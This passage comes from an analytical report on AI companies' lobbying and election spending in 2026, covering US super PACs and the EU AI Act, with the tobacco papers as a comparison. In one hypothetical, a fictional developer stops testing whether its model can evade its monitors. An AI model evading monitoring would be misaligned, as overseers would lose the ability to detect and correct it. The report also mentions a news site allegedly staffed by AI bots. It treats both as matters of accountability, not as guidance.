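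Politico published its story after Trump had pulled the order, so the story can't have caused that decision, but it could still affect a replacement. Officials were reportedly considering either rewording the 90-day review or removing the voluntary process entirely, and critics now knew which clause to defend. To credit the leak with saving that clause, a researcher would need to know when officials settled its wording and whether the publicity influenced them.

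By October the federal government was moving towards more oversight. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the first meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, which commissioned a report on AI risks and ordered work on incident reporting. That summer's AI incidents are a more likely cause of this shift than a draft that leaked in May.

### Advertisements, influencers and shell companies

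Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, the super PAC network that supports national rules overriding state laws, began in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million on friendly politicians of both parties. Citation Needed's tracker describes the network as explicitly modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, with which it shares a strategist.

Its advertisements are the best-documented part of its outside lobbying. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, for the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns using Google's public archive of political advertising and federal election filings. One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". Another called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded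 both, through a separate super PAC for each party. Neither advertisement mentioned AI, though the one for Gober referred to technology investment that would "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

There is nothing contradictory about supporting candidates in both parties to get the same AI policy from each, but the advertisements hid the donors' real interest from voters. They also suggest that the network's strategists didn't expect its position on AI to win votes, which fits Culpepper's view that business does best when an issue gets little attention.

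Sledge found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Election filings show whom a committee paid, but if it pays a new company that then pays everyone else, readers may never learn who did the work. The payments are documented, and a watchdog alleges that they broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

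Three more findings, of widely varying strength, appear on QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign site that urges politicians to refuse the network's money.

- **Paid influencers.** WIRED reported that the network was paying TikTok influencers to spread fear about China's progress in AI. Payment is a factual matter that a contract or an invoice can settle.
- **A news site without reporters.** Model Republic reported that the journalists at a site called Acutus were AI bots. It was more cautious about the connection to politics, saying that the super PAC "appears to be" using the site.
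- **An anonymous account.** The Midas Project, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed, alleges that the network was behind "Jonathan Doomer", an account on X that posed as an AI critic and called for political violence. An anonymous account is very hard to trace, and the Midas Project is an opponent of OpenAI, so this claim needs the most caution.

QuitGPT introduces all three with "allegedly". It is less careful when it says that "ChatGPT and Palantir" built the super PAC, because the documented donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, who gave as individuals.

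The campaign shows who used the reporting. It says more than 50 organisations joined its coalition, and it lists Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan among those who pledged to refuse Leading the Future's support. They probably gave up little by pledging, because a network that opposes strict regulation was unlikely to support them. A pledge from a member of Congress the network had already helped would have been better evidence that exposure changed someone's conduct.

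### Public First's money

Public First, the rival network that supports tighter rules, uses many of the same methods.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known sources | Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to the nonprofit Public First Action |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
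| Part that can hide its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Advertisements that omit AI | Yes, for McAdams and Gober | Yes, for Colin Allred and Carlos De La Cruz |

Allred is a Democrat and De La Cruz a Republican, both in Texas. Like Leading the Future, Public First's super PACs supported or criticised Trump depending on which voters they wanted to reach.

Anthropic said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while policy took shape, WYSU (2026) reports, and it barred the nonprofit Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on elections. Koltai found that Public First Action gave about $24 million to its three super PACs. Both can be true if other donors supplied that $24 million, but then the condition may make little practical difference. If the nonprofit received, for example, $40 million from Anthropic and $25 million from others, it could spend the others'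 money on elections and Anthropic's on everything else, as it might have done without the condition. Readers can't check who supplied the $24 million, because the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors.

Public First's public goals are easier to identify. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that its nonprofit announced a $15 million project in July to win over conservatives. Shultz (2026) revealed in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had begun to give to Republican causes. In a single study, the Campaign Legal Center criticises donors connected to both companies for the same reason, that a very small group can drown out other people's views.

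One important difference is that nobody has documented paid influencers or an AI-written news site on Public First's side. That may be because the group doesn't use them, or because the watchdogs that look for such tactics mostly agree with it about regulation.

### The race for New York's 12th district

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for the Democratic congressional nomination in Manhattan. Leading the Future attacked him and Public First supported him. Stan's later figures are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, whom the retiring congressman had endorsed.

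Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the network gained little in policy. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, Hashim and Irwin report. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that the network didn't celebrate because it knew it hadn't caused Bores's defeat. But Calvin wanted laws like Bores's to succeed, and the network may have kept quiet because boasting would have been unpopular.

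Federal filings recorded the spending, and Bores talked about it openly. He told Sledge that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which may be true, but voters who knew that the industry was attacking him still chose someone else. Public First also spent nearly twice as much as its rival and lost. The race is therefore poor evidence that AI money can defeat a candidate or that exposing such money can save one.

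### Why the networks held back

AI super PACs did not do their biggest spending in the autumn, though Leading the Future had $31 million ready in July and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) suggested they might. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The final share was probably a little higher, since Leading the Future's $4.8 million for a Senate candidate in South Carolina is alone 6 percent of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent during the whole cycle.

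Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centres and feared losing their jobs. Hashim and Irwin also blame the public's mood, and add that Leading the Future raised nothing in the third quarter. According to an aide, the Democratic donor Ron Conway regretted giving to it.

A shortage of money can't be the main reason, because the network finished with more than $20 million unspent. Unpopularity explains Leading the Future's caution better than Public First's, since most voters already agree with Public First about regulation. Both networks may also be cautious because they want friends in both parties. A group can support a Republican in one primary and a Democrat in another, but in a contested general election it has to help one party take a seat from the other. In safe seats, it can win favor with future members of Congress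 without choosing between the parties. Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future had already alienated some of its bipartisan donors with partisan moves.

Fairshake, a network with the same design, took that risk when the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. So the design alone doesn't explain the retreat, and fear of an angry public probably contributed. Sledge's story appeared five days before the election, too late to have caused the retreat it described. Earlier stories about influencers and hidden funding may have made donors more nervous, but none has said so.

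### OpenAI and its president's donations

OpenAI's attempt to distance itself from Leading the Future is better documented, because reporters obtained internal messages. The network had said that Brockman and his wife would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026. The New York Times revealed on September 30 that the second half never arrived. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) gives the order of events.

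1. In February 2026 Leading the Future told the Times that the money would come by the end of March. It did not.
2. In May OpenAI employees questioned Chris Lehane, the company's top lobbyist, about the network at what one of them called a tense meeting.
3. On June 1 the company published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it.
4. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become a distraction, and that he had no plans to give more.
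5. In July some employees promised a combined total of over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

The Times story came more than three months after Brockman's message, so it revealed the decision but did not cause it. Employees are the most likely cause. Brockman mentioned them himself, and *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which is based on the internal messages, credits them in its headline. However, the March deadline had passed before the May meeting, so Brockman may already have had doubts, or the payment may just have been late.

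The press may have influenced the employees. Hashim and Irwin write that Transformer's own reporting "reportedly" helped fuel the backlash. Transformer has an interest in believing this, but the claim is plausible because its readers include many people who work in AI. The claim would be stronger if an employee who spoke at the meeting said an article had persuaded them to.

This route would differ from any in the theories of voters and officials. Few voters would change their vote over a super PAC's donors, but OpenAI's researchers are a small group who know the subject well and could easily find work at a competitor. Olson argued that small groups organise more easily, which usually helps industry but here helped the company's critics.

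OpenAI also had reasons that didn't depend on its staff. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability told Inc. (2026) that top executives' political gifts can pose a serious risk to a company. Its policy was changing too. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements, a position that would have been hard to reconcile with support for a network known for opposing regulation.

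The extent of OpenAI's involvement in Leading the Future is still disputed. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says the company has never given to a super PAC and does not direct the network. It also says that advocacy groups should not use "tactics like astroturfing", meaning paid campaigns disguised as popular movements. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* found that one of the network's operatives had called the company a "corporate funder" with "a say". The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, alleges that the network was the idea of Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist. Lehane told WIRED only that he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way". OpenAI's denial that it gave money could be true even if Lehane helped to start the network.

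Whatever the cause, this was a limited change of conduct. Leading the Future lost $25 million it had expected but had already received $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz.

### The November results and the federal bills

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped them. In South Carolina, Leading the Future's candidate, Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Stan notes that most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, so Public First's position on AI did not protect its Republican candidates in a bad year for their party.

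White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races that had been called by the morning after the election. The side supported by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of them. Most of the money came from cryptocurrency, so the count is weak evidence about AI spending alone, but it helps in interpreting the success rates that the super PAC networks advertise. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that Fairshake advertised a rate of about 92 percent after winning all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent mostly on safe seats, so it could report a similarly high but uninformative rate.

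The debate over preemption had already shifted before the election. In May, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was offering mandatory transparency rules in return for a moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer argued that campaigners would not accept this offer after Illinois passed its audit law, because they would have to give up audits that a state already required. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was negotiating with Obernolte at the time, which annoyed her party's leaders.

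By December Trahan had her own bill, the revised FRONTIER Act. Like its two main competitors, it would leave stronger state laws in place. Her earlier drafts are therefore the best evidence of whether the October leak of Anthropic's proposal had any effect. If they never had a preemption clause, or lost it in the summer, the state laws and the AI incidents would explain its absence better than the leak.

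The other two bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, go further. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican supporter, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This is almost the opposite of the liability shield that OpenAI supported in Illinois. The act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

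None of the three bills had become law by early December, according to the comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed, which will give lobbyists and reporters new drafts to work on. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Even if the new Congress passed it within months, companies could lobby over the details until the second half of 2028. The presidential campaign would be underway by then, and Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to regroup for it.

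## The European Union's AI Act

In late October 2020 the French magazine Le Point published a confidential Google plan for resisting new EU rules on internet companies. The plan described a 60-day campaign to remove "unreasonable constraints" on Google's business and "increase pushback" on Thierry Breton, the European commissioner in charge of the rules, Silicon UK reported. Google had already arranged a video call between Breton and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Deccan Herald, Breton showed Pichai the document on the call and said there was no need to play one part of the Commission against another. Pichai apologised but said he had neither seen nor approved the plan. Breton said afterwards that he found the tactics "a bit old fashioned", as Subramaniam (2020) reports in *Google CEO apologizes to EU commissioner over retaliation plan*.

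The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December, and it became law in 2022. The leak probably had little effect on it, because officials had been preparing the proposal long before Le Point's story and nobody has identified a clause that changed afterwards. The embarrassment did not discourage lobbying either. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) cites a study that puts the technology industry's EU lobbying spending at €151 million in 2025, up 55 percent since 2021, which implies about €97 million in 2021.

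### OpenAI's white paper

The AI Act, as the Commission proposed it in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use. Software that ranks job applicants is "high-risk", for example, so its provider has to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. General-purpose systems fit this scheme badly because customers can use them for almost anything. If a company builds recruitment software on another developer's model and is solely responsible for it, the company has to vouch for a model it can't inspect. Making the developer responsible for every use would place heavy duties on it even when customers mostly use the model to write emails.

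In June 2023 TIME magazine revealed that OpenAI had argued against parts of the proposed AI Act. For *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used freedom-of-information requests to obtain records of the company's meetings with the Commission and a seven-page white paper it had sent to EU officials in September 2022. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. When the article appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring world capitals to call for AI regulation. A month earlier he had asked the US Congress to create a licensing agency for the most powerful systems.

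The table compares the white paper's main requests with the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | Parliament's text in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Earlier wording to that effect was gone, and "foundation models" had a shorter list of duties |
| Drop an amendment making systems high-risk if their output could pass for human work | The amendment was gone |
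| Exempt uses that only assist people, such as drafting exam questions | A new exemption covered systems with no material effect on human decisions |
| Let developers make urgent safety updates without a long official assessment | No match reported |

"They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. That accurately describes the first three rows, but it doesn't show that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google, which had much larger lobbying operations, also wanted the developers of general-purpose systems to carry less of the burden. OpenAI said that officials had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

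OpenAI's public and private positions were also less contradictory than they looked. A person can want licences for very powerful future models and still think GPT-3 shouldn't face the same rules as software that ranks job applicants. It is fairer to criticise OpenAI for keeping its self-interested argument private while making the more popular one in public.

### What the final Act required

TIME published its story six days after Parliament's vote, so it could affect only the next stage, the trilogues. In these closed-door negotiations, representatives of Parliament, the Commission and the member states' governments agree on a final text.

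The main threat to the rules for general-purpose models came that November from governments. Reporters obtained a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding duties. France hoped to help Mistral, a young French developer that former digital minister Cédric O was advising. The leak gave researchers and campaigners about three weeks to object before the final session, but Parliament's negotiators already knew what the governments wanted and had refused to drop binding rules.

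The deal reached on December 8 kept those rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois and California. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

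Nothing links TIME's story to this result. Negotiators did not make general-purpose models high-risk by default, and they kept an exemption very similar to the one in the table's third row. They imposed more duties on the strongest models than OpenAI had suggested in 2022, but Parliament had voted for duties on such models before the story appeared. ChatGPT's popularity since November 2022 is a much better explanation for the lawmakers' interest.

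### The code of practice

The Act describes the duties of developers of powerful models in general terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code with input from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

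In April 2025, the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that large developers had attended separate workshops with the experts who were still drafting the code, while most other participants had much less access. The groups also criticised the latest draft for making it optional to assess some risks, such as discrimination. The final code was somewhat firmer about fundamental rights. The report may have contributed to this, but members of Parliament and civil society groups had complained about the same draft, and none of the drafters has credited the report.

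The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. Developers can use the code to show how they comply, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company is obeying the law. Companies that refuse to sign have the same legal duties and must show in another way that they meet them.

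In its customer guide *EU AI Act*, OpenAI says it supports the Act's codes of practice and has published a framework explaining how its safety work matches them. Reporters can compare that framework with what OpenAI does, much as the Midas Project did under California's SB 53.

### Leaked drafts of the digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the Act before most of its high-risk rules had taken effect. The changes were part of the "digital omnibus", a pair of bills amending many technology laws, one on AI and the other mainly on data and privacy. Drafts leaked about two weeks before the official release. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, had analysed a draft by November 6. Its article *127 organisations denounce “biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history”* (Agence Europe) reports that campaign groups published a joint letter five days later.

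The European Commission's official proposal was friendlier to industry on the timing of the AI Act's high-risk rules than an early leaked draft. On November 10, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft contained no delay to the AI rules. The Commission's November 19 proposal would delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). The leak did not necessarily backfire, since the French and German governments were pressing for simpler rules and the Commission's leaders may have left the most contentious decision until last.

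The privacy bill moved at least partly in the other direction. The privacy campaign group noyb wrote in *Digital Omnibus* (noyb, 2025) that the Commission had removed some heavily criticised changes "in an effort to ease the opposition" but had added others. As one of the critics, noyb had an interest in believing that criticism worked. But its main message was that the proposal was still bad, so it had little reason to exaggerate the improvements.

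### Matching clauses to lobbying papers

Two months later, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compared the proposals with the industry's papers. The trade group DigitalEurope had asked for the high-risk rules to be delayed until at least 12 months after technical standards were ready. Google wanted developers to be allowed to use sensitive personal data to detect bias in any AI system or model, not only high-risk systems. The Commission proposed something close to both requests. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group that promoted the research, counted close matches for seven of the eight changes studied.

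The two watchdogs, which were campaigning against the proposals, assembled this evidence from public records. Most of it came from responses to public consultations and from Germany's lobbying register, where companies have to publish many of their position papers.

The two groups' comparison shows that industry got several things it wanted, but not how often it asked and failed, or whether officials would have made the same changes anyway. A list of seven granted requests would look just as damning if companies had made 80. The Commission rejected some large requests, including Meta's call to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act. The groups also concede that insurers, not technology companies, seem to have been decisive on one change, which concerned automated decisions about people.

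One of the matches concerned the exemption that resembled OpenAI's 2022 request. Under the final Act, a company can decide for itself that a system used in a high-risk field, such as recruitment, isn't high-risk, but it must register the system in a public database. Dot Europe, another trade group, wanted to remove this requirement, and the Commission proposed doing so. Reporters would have lost a list of companies that had exempted themselves.

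The member states' governments restored a simplified version of the registration duty in March 2026, along with a stricter test for using sensitive data (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and the final law keeps both. This is the best evidence that scrutiny changed the text of the AI Act, but the watchdogs' report may not have caused the change. EU data protection authorities advised keeping the duty in an opinion dated January 20, and the governments' position reflected some of their concerns (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The Good Lobby wrote about the watchdogs' research only on January 19, so the authorities must have drafted most of their opinion without it. Governments also have more reason to listen to their own regulators than to a campaign group.

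Lawmakers also shortened a grace period for labelling AI-generated content. A leaked draft would have given existing systems an extra year to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm CMS in *EU’s ‘Digital Omnibus on AI’ points to pragmatic fixes* (CMS, 2025). The final law allows four months. The leak may have helped by drawing early attention to the clause, but no direct evidence links it to the shorter period.

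The privacy bill, which is not yet law, shows that an improvement in a draft may not last. In early 2026 a leaked paper showed that governments wanted to drop the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, and EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus*, took this as a sign that policymakers were listening to critics. Rudl (2026) reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* that in October the governments agreed on a position that would still make it easier to train AI on personal data.

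### The case for simplification

The Commission's strongest argument for delay is that companies can't easily follow rules whose technical standards don't exist yet. In the 2026 regulation, the European Union says the burden is heavier than it had expected because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. A small firm that builds recruitment software might spend heavily on testing, then find that the official standard requires a different test.

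Companies also warned that compliance costs could hold back innovation, Tech Policy Press reports. Anne Le Hénanff, France's minister for AI, supported the postponement because the Act "comes with too many uncertainties", according to Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*. A legislator could accept both arguments even after reading every lobbying paper, because neither depends on secret influence.

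The estimated savings are modest. PPC Land cites an initial Commission estimate of €297 million to €433 million, at most about one euro per person in the EU. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, called the package's savings estimates overly simplistic and warned that several amendments could create more legal uncertainty. The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment. Tech Policy Press reports noyb's claim that some Commission departments had only five working days to review a draft of more than 180 pages.

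Many companies thought the changes were too timid. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry found the reforms too slow, while rights groups thought they went too far. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, the delay gives companies an opportunity to lobby for larger cuts before the rules begin.

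### The law at the end of 2026

Parliament approved the AI omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and it took effect in late July 2026. The high-risk rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The omnibus also bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

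Most of the delay doesn't affect frontier developers' main duties. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The omnibus even gives the Commission's AI Office more power by putting it in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Campaigners who call the omnibus a general retreat from AI regulation are therefore partly wrong about the frontier rules.

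By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group. The incidents had made headlines worldwide, and the coverage may have made it harder for officials to ignore them. But developers must report serious incidents under the Act anyway, so the Commission had its own reason to ask. It had not shown that the companies broke the law.

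An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, points out that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to verify those declarations and to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

### Public records in Brussels and Washington

A reporter investigating AI lobbying can get some important documents more easily in Brussels than in Washington, but has less information about money.

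| | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sent to officials | Access law covers the Commission, Parliament and governments' joint body, the Council | Freedom of Information Act covers agencies but not Congress |
| Meetings | Commissioners, senior officials and members of Parliament publish many of theirs | No general duty for members of Congress |
| Lobbying money | Yearly estimates in a joint transparency register | Quarterly reports, with legal penalties for false filing |
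| Final bargaining | Closed trilogues | Often private, but votes on amendments may be public |
| Elections | No equivalent of super PACs at EU level | Unlimited independent spending |

Suppose Northmoor, the fictional developer, sends the same amendment to a US senator and a Commission official. A reporter has a right to request the Commission's copy but needs a source to get the senator's. TIME's story depended on this right. But requests are often slow, and officials can refuse them to protect business secrets, an investigation or an unfinished decision. TIME published the white paper nine months after OpenAI sent it, after Parliament had voted.

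The meeting records also show patterns of influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of Parliament since the 2024 election, compared with one during the previous five-year term. The records don't show what Meta asked for at each meeting, and they don't cover every informal conversation.

Trilogues are harder to follow. Negotiators work from long tables that compare each institution's version of a clause with possible compromises, and new versions can circulate for weeks before the public sees one. An EU court ruled in 2018 that Parliament couldn't keep such documents secret just because negotiations were under way. But a reporter who formally requests them may not get an answer before the deal is done, so most timely stories still depend on a leak.

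With less election money, lawmakers face one less source of pressure, but journalists also lose one of the easiest stories to tell. Companies in Brussels rely more on trade groups, technical advice and sympathetic governments, which fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics.

Those tools are especially useful in the committees that write technical standards. A company that follows an official standard for high-risk AI is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Private European standards organisations do much of the drafting. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the 143 members of their joint AI committee represented companies or consultancies. Many members are there because they understand the technology, and without them the standards would probably be unworkable. But the meetings are closed, the drafts are hard to obtain,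 and a change from "must test" to "should consider testing" can weaken a legal requirement without a vote in Parliament. A reporter who wants to know who proposed the change will usually have to persuade someone on the committee to talk.

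## Documents, inside sources and newsrooms that cover AI

Reporters who investigate lobbying in Brussels or Washington usually need a document or someone willing to talk. The tobacco industry's internal papers are the best-known example of what documents can achieve, so they are a useful standard for judging the evidence journalists have on AI companies.

### The tobacco papers

In April 1994 the heads of the seven largest US tobacco companies told a House subcommittee that nicotine was not addictive. A government official, disturbed by their testimony, gave the New York Times internal papers from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. According to the Roanoke Times' *Tobacco Company Kept Studies Quiet* (1994), a reprint of the resulting article, the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, had written in 1963: "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug." Yeaman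 suggested telling the surgeon general what the company knew, but it kept its research secret for 30 years and stopped work on a safer cigarette.

Brown & Williamson said a former law firm employee had stolen the papers, and it had a court order against their release. The newspaper's lawyer answered that the order bound only the parties to that lawsuit. An anonymous source called "Mr. Butts" sent another set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who gave it to the university's library. The company sued to get the papers back and lost. Glantz (2021) recalls in *Tobacco documents* that the company also released about 4,000 pages of its own to counter the leak, but these filled gaps in the first set and made the story even more damaging.

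Lawsuits then produced far more documents than the leaks had. Four states sued the industry in 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers, and the rest followed. Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Minnesota's attorney general, Skip Humphrey, broke with precedent by insisting that the state's 1998 settlement open millions of pages of these documents to the public. Later that year, 46 states signed a national settlement that required yearly payments, restricted advertising and made the companies publish their documents online. The industry initially handed over 40 million pages, according to the UCSF Library, which still keeps them.

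Federal regulation took longer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) believed it could regulate cigarettes only if it proved that nicotine was addictive and that companies deliberately controlled the dose to keep smokers addicted, so papers about the companies' intentions had a direct legal use. The agency issued a rule against underage smoking in 1996, but in 2000 the Supreme Court decided that Congress had never given the agency authority over tobacco, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes*. Bills to grant that authority passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* notes, but neither became law. President Obama signed one on June 22, 2009, according to the FDA's *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act*.

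The federal law came 15 years after the first leak, even though few corporate documents are more incriminating. By then Philip Morris, the market leader, supported federal regulation, while its smaller rivals complained that the law would protect its position. The documents influenced the states' settlements much sooner than they influenced federal law, and changing federal law also required a split in the industry.

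The archive also has gaps. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute*, a study of how cigarette makers approached a scientific committee, found that the companies still withheld some key papers as privileged or confidential. It also concluded that the written record alone couldn't prove that the companies' presentations had caused a particular outcome. Even with 40 million pages, reporters still need to find out why officials made a decision.

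### Proof of private knowledge

Most lobbying papers show only what a company wanted. In the white paper that TIME obtained through a freedom-of-information request, for example, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk, which it may have sincerely believed. Yeaman's memo is much stronger evidence because it contradicts what his company told the public for decades.

A company's conduct can also reveal what it believes. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a series of papers in the medical journal JAMA, describes how lawyers steered Brown & Williamson's scientists away from certain research. If the company had really doubted that smoking was addictive or caused disease, it would have had no reason to fear the results.

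Suppose a reporter obtains two emails from Northmoor, the fictional AI developer. In the first, a lobbyist complains that independent audits would cost $4 million a year and delay new models. Northmoor could make that argument at a public hearing, so the email has little news value. In the second, a lawyer tells engineers to stop testing whether a model can evade its monitors, because an auditor might ask for the results. Northmoor can hire an expert to say that its model is safe, but the expert can't explain why the company stopped testing. Evidence like the second email avoids the problem Shapiro described, in which readers can't tell which side's expert is right.

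Documents of the second kind may be harder to find in AI than they were in tobacco, because AI companies don't deny the general danger. Several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, so a leaked memo saying the same thing wouldn't contradict their public position. The documents worth looking for contradict a specific assurance, such as a claim that a named model passed a test or that a safeguard was working on the day the model was released.

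California's SB 53 gives such papers some legal force, since it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. One engineer's worried message wouldn't prove bad faith, because people in a large company disagree. Yeaman's memo was so hard to dismiss because he was his company's top lawyer and was summarising its own research for colleagues.

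### Gaps in US lobbying disclosures

The easiest documents for reporters to get are the quarterly reports that federal law requires lobbyists to file. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) shows what they contain. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. It lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met lawmakers from both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

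The quarterly report lists the subjects and institutions involved, but not which lawmakers Anthropic met or what it asked them for. The law doesn't require lobbyists to state a position or attach the papers they hand out. That October, Politico's leaked copy of the company's draft bill showed what it was asking for.

The reports also combine unrelated subjects. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the Substack author cainhillier examined a late-2024 report of a $60,000 payment from Microsoft to a Washington firm. The report covered AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance, competition policy and two patent bills. Microsoft might have spent nearly all the money on patents or nearly all of it on AI. Searching thousands of reports doesn't solve this. A search for "safety" returns lobbying about children's exposure to harmful content as well as about dangerous models, and until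 mid-2025 a search for "preemption" turned up mostly banks.

The same problem affects the totals that journalists publish. Bloomberg Government found that lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the last quarter of 2025, 38 percent more than a year earlier. The trend is probably real, but part of the increase may come from clients adding "artificial intelligence" to reports on work they were already paying for.

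Hired lobbyists can also have several clients in the same industry. The campaign group Issue One found that 31 lobbyists at private firms represented two or more of six large technology and AI companies in the second quarter of 2026. A congressional aide who meets one of them may not know which client a suggestion is meant to help.

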